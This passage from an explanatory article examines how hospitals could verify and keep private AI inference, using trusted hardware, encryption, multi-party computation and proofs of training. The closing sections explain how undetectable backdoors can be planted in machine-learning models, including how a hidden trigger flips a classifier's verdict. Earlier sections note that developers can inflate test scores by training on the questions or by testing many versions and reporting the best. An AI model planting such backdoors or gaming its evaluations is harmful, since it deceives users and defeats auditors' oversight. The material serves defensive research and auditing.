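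Intel's older chips for personal computers had stronger memory protection of this kind, but for at most 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave it up to protect as much as a terabyte. With one version number for each 64-byte block, 512 megabytes needs about 8 million of them and a terabyte about 17 billion. Intel has said that it can't change the encryption in existing processors through an update, so customers have to wait for new ones. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors, which suggests that AMD now accepts some responsibility for defending against physical attacks.

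A chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. A thief who forges reports for only one hospital may go unnoticed for years.

Until better chips arrive, the makers rely on physical security. After WireTap, a predecessor of TEE.fail, Intel advised keeping servers in secure physical environments and using cloud companies with independent physical security (The Hacker News, 2025). Guards and locked cages keep outsiders away from the wires, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list people they would not stop: a rogue technician, someone who tampers with a server in transit, and officials with legal power to demand access. Physical security also does not protect against Mior, which requires no physical access.

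The hospital also has to know that the server is in such a building, and ordinary attestation contains no evidence of location. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares two ways to supply it. In Intel's design, each machine creates an identity when a data centre installs it, and the data-centre company signs a statement that this identity belongs to its inventory. The chip includes the identity in every report, and the hospital checks that it matches the one in the company's statement. The other design, DCEA, combines evidence from the chip maker and from a second security chip that the data-centre company vouches for. It also measures the hypervisor and limits how long a reply may take, which can expose an impostor that relays requests over a long distance.

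Proof of location helps when the provider rents its machines, as the hospital's does. The hospital can then distrust the provider and rely on the data-centre company to keep people away from the hardware. If the provider is also the data-centre company, it is vouching for itself. The statement also only describes where the machine was at some earlier time. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could take a registered machine out of the building, and it would keep producing valid evidence until the statement expired or someone corrected the inventory.

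Users can go further and accept only listed processors, which makes a key stolen from any other chip useless. This matters most in open networks, where strangers contribute machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recalls that the WireTap paper advised such networks against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". However, a key stolen from a listed processor before the chip reached the data centre would still work.

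A deployment can also require evidence from two chip makers, as Apple does for its servers in Google's data centres. This helps less if the chips share a weakness, such as the lack of memory freshness in both Intel's and AMD's server processors. Both pieces of evidence must also come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker can supply one of them from another machine, as TEE.fail showed with GPU evidence.

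Adding a chip from a second maker may make the attestation harder to forge, but if that chip handles readable data, it also gives an attacker another place to steal it. If the notes are readable inside both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, an attacker who can read the memory of either one gets the notes.

### Checking the result instead of the chip

A proof of inference removes the need to trust the provider's hardware for integrity. The hospital checks the proof on its own computer, and the check fails if the result is wrong, whether the provider's GPU was faulty, counterfeit or backdoored. The provider could even make the proof on machines that no chip maker vouches for. The hospital still has to trust the computer that runs the check, but it can choose that computer and repeat the check on one from another maker.

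The proof doesn't keep the doctor's notes confidential, because the machine that makes it still needs them in readable form. A provider could run the prover inside a protected environment to get both confidentiality and proof of correct computation. If someone then broke the hardware, the notes would leak, but the provider still couldn't pass off a false computation as the right one.

Full proofs take a lot of computation, so some designs use a small trusted component to check a large untrusted one. A protected environment on an ordinary processor sends the matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU, then checks each result with Freivalds' test. The processor computes the remaining steps.

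Attention makes this slow. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each attention unit compares every token with every other and produces 36 million scores. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 1,024 of these units, for a total of about 37 billion scores. In the basic design, all of them must move between the GPU and the protected processor, which also computes all the exponentials.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system in which the GPU computes the exponentials too and the processor checks them. The processor does this checking while the GPU carries out its next piece of work. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the basic design, and 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as a protected processor working alone. The tests used models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

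They also found that zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, took about a hundred times as long as VeriAttn. Sable and FlashProve are far faster than zkLLM, so VeriAttn's lead over current proofs may be much smaller. VeriAttn's guarantee is also weaker than a proof's, because the GPU computes in floating point, so the checks have to allow for rounding, and because the user has to trust the processor that runs them. Someone who extracts that processor's attestation key can falsely claim that every check passed.

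VeriAttn works with any GPU, so the hospital no longer has to trust the GPU's maker for a correct answer. It does not address confidentiality. Some earlier designs hide the data from the GPU by masking it. Suppose the processor has to multiply a secret 12 by a weight of 3, using arithmetic modulo 97. It adds a random 50 and sends 62 to the GPU, which returns 186, or 89 modulo 97. The processor subtracts 50 × 3, or 53 modulo 97, and gets 36. The 62 reveals nothing about the 12, because any secret number could have produced it. This works for multiplication by a weight but not for an exponential, where the processor can't simply subtract the effect of the mask. VeriAttn's main speedup comes from computing the exponentials on the GPU, so it would need another way to hide the data.

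### The chip maker

With all these protected environments, the hospital still has to trust the company that designed the chip. AMD (2020) limits what it promises for its own SEV-SNP, warning readers to interpret each description of the technology "as a goal". A design mistake like the one behind Mior can undo the protection for every customer at once, and a deliberate back door could look much the same from outside.

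The hospital also trusts the factory that made its server's processor, because the chip has billions of transistors and a customer can't inspect them without destroying it. Other companies assemble the server, ship it, install it and maintain its firmware, and any of them might change something. Apple deals with this by controlling much of the process for its own servers, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach object that outsiders can't verify that process.

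A chip maker can also use its root key to issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist and sign any report in that chip's name. A thief who stole the key could do the same, and so could a government that forced the maker to cooperate. None of them would need an interposer, and neither memory freshness nor a guarded building would stop them.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest chips whose hardware and software outsiders can verify, with keys that come from physical unclonable functions. These circuits turn small manufacturing variations in each chip into a key, so the manufacturer never has to choose the key or store a copy. Someone would still have to certify that the key belongs to a real chip of the published design.

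## Can a user's data be hidden from the provider?

A provider that advertises "zero-knowledge proofs" can still read all the notes a hospital sends it. Zero knowledge protects the secrets of whoever makes the proof. In a proof of inference that is the provider, so the proof hides the model's weights from the hospital, but the provider still has to read the notes to run the model. If the hospital ran a model itself and proved the result to an insurer, the same kind of proof would hide the notes from the insurer. People also often misapply the label "ZK" to proofs that are merely short, as Allen and colleagues point out.

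A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides the user's data from the machine's operator but still processes it unencrypted inside the chip. Two cryptographic methods let a service compute an answer without any one company seeing the data.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

A toy version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 illustrates homomorphic encryption with whole numbers. The hospital's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the hospital adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001. So 2 becomes 2 + 30 + 47 × 1,001 = 47,079, and 3 becomes 3 + 10 + 82 × 1,001 = 82,095. To decrypt, the hospital divides by 1,001 and takes the last digit of the remainder.

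The provider adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 129,174. The hospital divides this by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 45, whose last digit, 5, is the answer. The provider can also multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows. For example, 4 × 47,079 leaves a remainder of 128, which gives 8. Most of a language model's computation consists of these two operations, because the provider knows the weights.

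The random multiple of 10 is called noise. Without it, the provider could guess the digits and find the key as a common factor. But the noise grows quickly when the provider multiplies encrypted numbers. The product of 47,079 and 82,095 leaves a remainder of 32 × 13 = 416, and its last digit, 6, is correct. If the provider multiplies by 47,079 again, the noisy value reaches 13,312, which is larger than the key. The remainder is then 299, so the hospital reads 9 instead of 2, the last digit of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. A larger key allows more multiplications before the result is wrong, but it makes every operation slower.

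Current systems for language models use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of approximate numbers into one ciphertext (an encrypted block). Each successive multiplication uses up part of a fixed budget. Before the budget runs out, the provider has to restore it through bootstrapping, an operation that doesn't reveal the data. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.8 milliseconds for one bootstrapping on an H100, a GPU that can do trillions of ordinary multiplications in that time.

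Softmax is especially slow to compute on encrypted data. In a proof, the provider can look up an exponential in a table, but here the input is encrypted, so the provider doesn't know which entry it needs. CKKS offers little beyond addition and multiplication, so designers replace the exponential with a polynomial. The polynomial 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 works well near 0. At -1 it gives 0.5 instead of 0.37, and at -5 it gives 8.5 instead of 0.007. Covering a wider range takes more terms and therefore more multiplications.

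Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, set the range for each function by running the model on sample text and adding a margin. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee every input will stay inside the range, so an unusual patient file might fall outside it. A few of a language model's internal numbers are also far larger than the rest, which widens the range for all of them. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, shrink these outliers without retraining the model, partly by putting extra tokens before the prompt.

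Writing an answer is harder than reading a prompt, because each new token needs another pass through the model. Llama-3-8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which fills only an eighth of a typical ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty space with copies of the list so the provider can do more of the work at once. It also stores the encrypted results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them.

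### Splitting the notes between two companies

In multi-party computation, the hospital splits each number into random shares and gives them to different companies. Suppose a layer of the model computes 3 × 12 + 2 × 5 = 46, where 12 and 5 come from the patient's notes. Working modulo 97, the hospital splits 12 into 50 and 59, and 5 into 20 and 82. Company A receives 50 and 20 and computes 3 × 50 + 2 × 20 = 190, which is 93 modulo 97. Company B receives 59 and 82 and computes 3 × 59 + 2 × 82 = 341, which is 50 modulo 97. The hospital adds 93 and 50 and gets 46 modulo 97. Neither company learns anything from its own shares, because any pair of secret numbers could have produced them.

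The attention step multiplies two secrets, which the companies can't do separately. In Donald Beaver's 1991 method, someone first gives them shares of two random numbers, say 7 and 30, and of their product, which is 16 modulo 97. To multiply 12 by 5, the companies reveal only the differences 12 - 7 = 5 and 5 - 30 = 72 modulo 97. They can then compute shares of 5 × 72 + 5 × 30 + 72 × 7 + 16, which equals 60 modulo 97.

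Each random number can hide only one secret. If 7 hid two secrets, subtracting one revealed difference from the other would give the gap between the secrets. The companies therefore need a lot of random material. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) used 160 gigabytes of it to run Llama-3.1-8B once on 64 tokens, or about fifty words.

They assume that a separate dealer prepares this material. A dealer that colluded with either company could read the notes, so the hospital has to trust the dealer too. The hospital could prepare the material itself, but uploading 160 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second would take three and a half hours.

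The two companies must not collude either. If both keep their shares, they could combine them even years later and recover the notes, and nobody outside would notice. *Beyond Latency* (2026) warns that independence is hard to guarantee when one provider controls all the servers or keeps them in the same place. It therefore treats a long-distance network, with a 70-millisecond round trip, as the realistic case.

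Ma and colleagues ran both companies' parts of the computation on one machine and calculated how long BERT-base, a language model with only 110 million weights, would take over two kinds of network. Their figures imply about 1,100 exchanges between the companies for each run. At 70 milliseconds per exchange, the network delays alone would add up to 78 seconds.

### Measured times

The table shows the newest results for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The network connection matters little under homomorphic encryption because the companies exchange no messages during the computation.

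| Source and method | Model and hidden tokens | Hardware and network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128 | One H100 | 94.5 seconds to read the prompt |
| The same | The same | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds to read the prompt |
| Fan and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128 | One H100 | 366 seconds to read the prompt |
| Park and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-2-7B, 128 of 4,096 | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds to read the prompt, 33 per new token |
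| Yu and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Under 100 seconds per new token |
| Ma and colleagues, two parties | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 | Two RTX PRO 6000s in one machine | 10.6 seconds for one pass, plus 6.6 to prepare |
| Pal and colleagues, two parties | Llama-2-7B, 131 | A100, fast local network | 22 seconds per new token |

At 33 seconds per token, a 96-token answer takes 53 minutes on eight GPUs. Park and colleagues got their figures by multiplying the time for one layer by 32, and the figures do not include the time to choose each next token. At the speed Pal and colleagues measured with two parties, the same answer would take about 36 minutes. Their report of almost the same speed over a long-distance network with 60-millisecond delays is hard to believe, because even for BERT-base the same method needs over 1,100 exchanges, whose delays alone would add up to more than a minute.

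None of the systems comes close to hiding the doctor's 27,000 tokens. Park and colleagues handle 4,096 tokens by hiding only the last 128 and leaving the rest readable to the provider. This would suit a private question about a published treatment guideline, but not one about a patient's file.

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) reviewed 20 systems that run language models under homomorphic encryption and found them roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Only a fifth of the systems ran a standard model unchanged with the whole prompt encrypted. The researchers conclude that the method now works for large models but remains impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for a response.

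An 8-billion-weight model also fits on a single good GPU, so if its weights are public, the hospital could buy one and run the model itself, without encryption or a provider. Homomorphic encryption would be most useful for models that are secret or too large for the hospital to run, but nobody has yet shown it working on the largest models.

TEEs are far faster. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined NVIDIA's protected mode with a monitor that keeps different users' data apart, and lost at most 10.7% of throughput. In their survey *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) recommend TEEs for large-scale use today and see homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal. To process forty pages of notes, the hospital currently has little choice but to use a TEE, although researchers have repeatedly broken the security of the chips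 it would have to trust.

### Integrity checks from hidden prompts

Encryption doesn't stop a provider from running a cheaper model on the encrypted notes. Fan and colleagues assume that the provider follows the protocol. The check tokens that Pal and colleagues hide in a prompt can help detect cheating, because the provider can't tell them apart from the other tokens. However, if a provider skips one random token out of 131, there is a 98% chance that it isn't one of the three check tokens.

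The second scheme covers every token. The hospital mixes one of 100 noise patterns into the numbers that represent its prompt. A small trained program then identifies the pattern from the model's output for each token. A provider that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with a 1% chance of being right. In multi-party computation, the check can also expose a company that departs from the protocol, as long as the companies don't all collude.

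The program identifies the pattern about 99% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, an honest provider would pass all the checks on a 128-token prompt only 28% of the time. The hospital could tolerate a few mismatches, but a dishonest provider could then skip a few tokens.

Pal and colleagues found their scheme about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, but that comparison is out of date because it uses a proof system from 2024 and counts a separate proof for each new token, which Sable doesn't need. Their scheme took 38 minutes for a 100-token answer, far longer than a Sable proof takes on a newer GPU. The scheme therefore adds little overhead only for a hospital that already uses hidden computation.

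### What leaks anyway

Encryption usually leaves the length of a message visible. An encrypted "yes" is typically one byte longer than an encrypted "no". Many services send their answers one token at a time, which can reveal the length of each token. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

Padding hides a request's exact length. Lee and colleagues suggest padding requests to a few standard sizes. If the hospital pads its 27,000 tokens to 32,768, an observer learns only the size class, but the provider has to compute on the padding too. The length of the answer can also leak. Under homomorphic encryption, the provider can't see the marker that ends an answer, so the hospital has to either say when to stop, which reveals the length, or have the provider generate the maximum length every time.

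The provider also has account and payment records. A burst of requests at 3 a.m. from a cancer unit's account reveals something about the unit's activity, even if nobody can read the requests. Relays hide the hospital's network address but not its account. Blind signatures, which David Chaum proposed in 1982, can separate payment from use. The provider sells vouchers and signs each one without seeing its serial number. When the hospital spends a voucher, the provider can confirm its own signature but can't tell who bought it. This helps only if many customers buy vouchers, since a single buyer would be easy to identify.

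Encryption no longer protects the answer once the hospital decrypts it. If the hospital's software sends "reduce the dose because of dialysis" to a pharmacy's ordering system, the pharmacy learns about the dialysis. Web searches also expose data, because a provider that can't read the model's search query can't run the search. The hospital has to decrypt the query and send it to a search company.

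Sharing the raw numbers behind an answer can be worse. In 2020 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that exact results decrypted under CKKS contain traces of the encryption noise. Someone who also has the ciphertexts can use these results to calculate the secret key. The hospital should therefore share only the words of the answer, or add fresh noise to the numbers first.

When prompts are hidden, the provider also can't screen them for misuse. Ma and colleagues suggest limiting who can use the service and how often, and checking answers when an authorised system decrypts them.

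### Why a provider can't prove deletion

Once the doctor has an answer, the hospital may want the provider to delete the notes. With ordinary computers, no proof can show that the provider kept no copy:

1. A computer that can read the notes can copy them without changing the original.
2. A provider with a hidden copy can delete the original and then send exactly the same messages as a provider that kept nothing.
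3. Any test that the honest provider passes, the dishonest one therefore passes too.

The argument fails if something limits what the provider can store or run. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described how a small device can prove that it has erased its memory. The device receives enough random data to fill its memory, then shows that it has stored all of the data, which leaves no room for the old contents. This doesn't work for a cloud company, which can always add another disk. Attestation can instead limit which software the provider runs, if the hospital trusts the chip maker and whoever examined the program.

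Homomorphic encryption makes it less important that the provider delete its data. If the provider only ever held a hospital's notes in encrypted form, the hospital can destroy its own key, and any remaining copies stay unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption. Medical notes can remain sensitive for decades, so the encryption has to resist attack for that long.

Quantum physics offers an exception in principle, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam designed an encryption scheme with certified deletion. The hospital stores random bits in single particles of light, using one of two methods for each particle. Measuring a particle by one method destroys a bit stored by the other. Bits stored by the first method help unlock the message, and bits stored by the second serve as checks.

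To prove deletion, the provider measures every particle by the second method and reports the results. The measurements give the right values for the checks and destroy the bits that unlock the message. A provider that used the first method to save those bits would have to guess the check values, and would get 100 of them right about once in 10^30 attempts.

A proof of deletion is useful only if the provider has not already read the user's data, since it could have made an ordinary copy. In 2022 Alexander Poremba combined certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, so that a quantum computer could process encrypted data and then prove that it had deleted them. To use this method with a language model, the provider would need a quantum computer that could run the whole model.

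In practice, the hospital has to rely on the provider's promise, which the provider may not be free to keep. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in their copyright case against the company. OpenAI's policy was to remove chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but the order required it to keep them. A district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, though it still had to keep those it had already saved.

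A user who deleted a chat in April 2025 could reasonably have expected it to be gone by the end of May. The court order would have overridden OpenAI's deletion policy even if OpenAI had been honest about it. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because it stored no logs for them. A court could also order a provider to keep encrypted notes, but nobody could read them without the hospital's key.

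## Can a provider prove what a model was trained on and how it scored in tests?

A provider that keeps a hospital's notes could train its next model on them. The hospital might want proof that the provider hasn't done this, that the training data didn't include the planted web pages with the wrong dose of blood thinner, or that the model earned its advertised score on a medical exam. A proof of inference covers none of this, because it starts from finished weights.

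### Proving the updates

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them after each batch of examples. Take a model with a single weight *w* that predicts *y* = *wx*. If *w* is 2 and the next example has *x* = 3 and *y* = 9, the model predicts 6. Its squared error is (3*w* - 9)², which has a slope of 18*w* - 54, or -18 at *w* = 2. The negative slope means a larger *w* would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 2 + 0.05 × 18 = 2.9, and the prediction improves to 8.7.

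A proof of training covers every such update:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the procedure, including the step size and the random seed.
2. For each update, it proves that the batch came from the committed data. It then proves the prediction (6), the slope (-18) and the new weight (2.9) with the same tools as a proof of inference.
3. It commits to the new weights, and the next update has to start from that commitment.
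4. It folds the proofs together. Each new proof also shows that a verifier would accept the previous one, so the last proof covers the whole run.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes a tenth of a second to check, however long the training. In the February 2024 version, proving took 22 minutes per update, so proving a run of 10,000 updates would take five months. *zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, needed less than a second per update for a different network of the same size, but the 22 minutes include folding each update's proof into the final one.

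For language models, researchers have so far proved only fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with extra training. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, the addition can be made from two smaller grids of 5,120 by 8 each, which reduces the number of weights to train from 26 million to 82,000.

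*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of LoRA updates for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. One update on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the update itself. For the slowest model, the proofs and commitments for a thousand updates would take about nine days. VFT, a newer system in their survey, needs 17 to 31 seconds per update on two to four GPUs and can combine the updates into one certificate, though Xia and colleagues found no reported model size.

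Such a proof would help a hospital that pays a provider to fine-tune a model on its records, because the provider could otherwise skip half of them to save money. The hospital may also want the training to include random noise that limits what the model can reveal about any one patient. Xia and colleagues list a system that can also prove that the noise was added, for models with up to 11 million weights.

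Some simple models have a single best setting of the weights. For these, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) have the developer prove that the final model is close to that setting, instead of proving each update. In the example above, a slope between -0.18 and 0.18 is enough to show that *w* is within 0.01 of the best value, 3. Language models have no single best setting, so this method doesn't work for them.

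### Sampling a frontier training run

By one estimate, proving the training of a leading model with existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes checking random parts of the run instead.

The developer first commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers per layer at every update, and the developer publishes the Merkle roots. The auditor's own device also hashes the traffic between the machines, which makes it harder to publish roots for a run that never happened. The auditor then picks an update and some of its numbers. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the update and proves that those numbers follow from the committed ones.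 The proofs can also include a running total of the computation, so a regulator could limit how much computation a developer uses.

For each matrix product it examines, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the checks miss all of them about once in 10^20 attempts. If 0.01% are wrong, the auditor finds an error only 37% of the time. The auditor also examines only some of the updates. If a developer put planted pages into 10 updates out of a million, an auditor who examined a thousand updates would have a 1% chance of catching it.

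Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs. Most of the increase comes from making the floating-point arithmetic repeatable to the last digit, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6 to 8.2%. The estimate excludes runs that split single layers across several chips, where the repeatable settings now available cut communication speed by 64 to 89%. The design also doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training in several data centres, so it would not fit many current models.

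Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. They say the riskiest is proving the backward pass, which computes the slopes, for a model with more than a million weights. This has been done for the two 10-million-weight networks above, although they write that nobody has done it. However, those proofs used whole-number arithmetic, and this design needs floating point.

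### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor who can see the data and weights doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that the developer hand over a record of the training run, containing the data in order, the settings and the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor reruns a few intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Rounding prevents an exact match, so the auditor has to accept small differences, and a cheating developer could exploit that tolerance.

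They added a test that requires no training. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. If a saved model predicts the texts it supposedly just trained on no better than other texts, the training record is false. This test can expose a developer that lists data it never used, but it is much weaker against one that omits data it did use, because the auditor doesn't have those texts to try.

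In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh made exact reruns of training possible. The developer trains at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the close cases, so that an auditor can round them the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2. Exact reruns allow refereed delegation to settle disputes about training too. The auditor still needs enough chips to repeat the training, which few organisations have for the largest models.

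### In the data, not in the data, or lawful and true

Suppose the developer commits to four numbered records, 12, 27, 41 and 58, in a Merkle tree. The developer can prove that record 41 is in the committed set by revealing the record and the two hashes needed to recompute the root. But the developer could still have skipped the record in training. A proof of training for the update that used the record would rule that out.

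Proving that record 33 is *not* in the set takes more work. If the list is in ascending order, the developer can do it by proving that record 27 is in second place and record 41 is in third. But if the list were 12, 27, 41, 33, the same proof would pass even though 33 is in the list. So the developer also has to prove, once for each list, that the numbers are in ascending order.

The list also has to be complete. A developer could leave record 33 out of the commitment and train on it anyway. To rule this out, the developer has to prove that every example in every update came from the list, and proving it for a sample of updates is not enough. This takes more computation than proving what is on the list, but the proof about the list is useless without it.

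Real documents have no natural numbering, so the developer would order them by their hashes. Adding a comma to a patient's file changes its hash completely, so a proof that the original file is absent doesn't rule out a copy with an extra comma or a summary of the same case. The proof also reveals the hashes of the neighbouring files. In 2003 Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian designed commitments that can prove whether an item is in a set without revealing those hashes or even how many items the set contains.

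No proof about a computation can show that the data was lawful or true. A hospital could publish a commitment to the records of patients who agreed to their use, and a developer could prove that it trained on no others. The proof would show that every training record was on the hospital's list, but not that the patients understood what they were agreeing to. Likewise, a developer can prove that a public classifier flagged less than 1% of its data as harmful, but the classifier may be wrong.

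Digital signatures can record where data came from. C2PA, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, attaches a signed history to a photograph or document. The history can name the camera or software that made the file and list later edits. A signature is still valid if a medical journal signs an article with the wrong maximum dose, or if a website signs photographs it had no right to publish.

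A signature does give the hospital someone to hold responsible. The hospital could accept only training data signed by publishers it trusts, which would have kept out the anonymous pages with the wrong dose.

### Tying a test score to the weights

A test is a series of model runs followed by marking, so a developer can prove a model's test score in much the same way as it proves a single answer. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues built a general tool that takes a model in a standard file format and proves the score of a committed set of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the largest model it produced a proof for at 250,000 weights, which is far too small to give useful medical advice. In ZkAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published the same year, the developer also commits to the training data. An auditor can then ask questions about the data or the model and get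 a proof with each answer.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of developers training on the test questions. The developer commits to the weights after the auditor decides what to measure and before the auditor sends the questions. The usual measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and 0.1 gives 2.3. The auditor can also measure the difference in loss between two groups of patients. An unusually low loss on one patient's file suggests that the model memorised it.

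For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations, measured separately, not a complete proof. Liang and colleagues' method proves only what the finished model can do, though they call it a proof of training. The proving time therefore doesn't depend on how long the model was trained.

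Anthropic's FlashProve could also prove a test score. By default, it confirms one token per prompt, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. At the earlier estimate of 0.6 cents per prompt, proving the answers to a thousand questions would cost about $6 and take one GPU two and a half hours, if each question fits into 1,024 tokens.

The alternative is to run the test in a TEE, which Christoph Schnabl and colleagues proposed in 2025 under the name Attestable Audits. They tried a prototype on Meta's Llama 3.1. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the auditor supplies encrypted questions, and neither sees the other's secret. The attestation links the score to the hashes of the weights, the questions and the test program. This takes little more time than an ordinary test, but someone who can forge an attestation can also invent a score. That risk is easier to manage during a test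 than in daily service, because a test is a one-off event. The auditor can watch over the machine, or repeat the test on another manufacturer's chips.

With either method, the hospital can prevent a provider from testing one model and serving another by having its software accept an answer only if the proof or attestation identifies the same weights as the test result. If the answer and the test result use different kinds of commitment to the weights, the provider also has to prove that both commitments are to the same weights. The test also has to use the system prompt and settings that the doctor will get.

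A developer can still test many versions and publish the best result. Suppose 20 versions each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. On a 100-question exam, the highest score will be nearly 79% on average. If the auditor enters every commitment in a public log before sending the questions, everyone can see how many versions were tested.

### Backdoors that no inspection finds

Even if a provider proves that a model scored very well in tests, the model can still contain a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to choose its answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe".

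The first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography needs this assumption. If it holds, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect by trying inputs. The trainer builds in a signature checker that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. An ordinary patient file almost never contains a valid signature, but someone with the secret key can create one by adjusting the last decimals of the lab results. The model then changes "unsafe" to "safe". An inspector who reads the weights might notice the checker, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

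The second theorem covers inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. If the assumption holds, a trainer can plant a backdoor in one type of network, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without a backdoor.

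This network computes many cosines of the input, each in a random direction, and adds them up with trained weights. The dishonest trainer picks directions that look random but share a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input changes only a few of its numbers, and only slightly, but shifts the angle in every cosine by about 180 degrees. An angle of 36 degrees, for example, becomes 216 degrees, and its cosine goes from 0.81 to -0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so a total of 0.3 becomes about -0.3 and the verdict flips.

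A developer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheat only in the choice of random numbers. A proof of training would therefore pass if the developer chose the seed. The auditor has to supply the seed, or generate it jointly with the developer so that neither controls it.

The second theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer whose random directions stay fixed during training. Language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive in such a model. They showed that extra training does not reliably remove a backdoor, because a trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training method no longer changes it.

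### Later results on backdoors

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the cosine backdoor gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, and it works for deep networks. It hides a pattern in a fixed random first layer that compresses the input. Adding the pattern to any input barely changes the output, so the owner can create two different images that produce nearly the same output.

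In a test with 100 inputs condensed to 10 numbers, the planted pattern moved the result by 0.00000000016. The best of three other search methods, working without the key, only got the change down to 0.03. With weaker settings, the honest and altered models are so similar that even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart. That guarantee doesn't cover a pattern as strong as the one in the test, where Bogdanov and colleagues can only conjecture that detection would take too much computation. The later layers must also preserve differences between their inputs, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary language models.

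*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is more encouraging. It considers attackers who can only mislabel training examples. If training teaches the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it too by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

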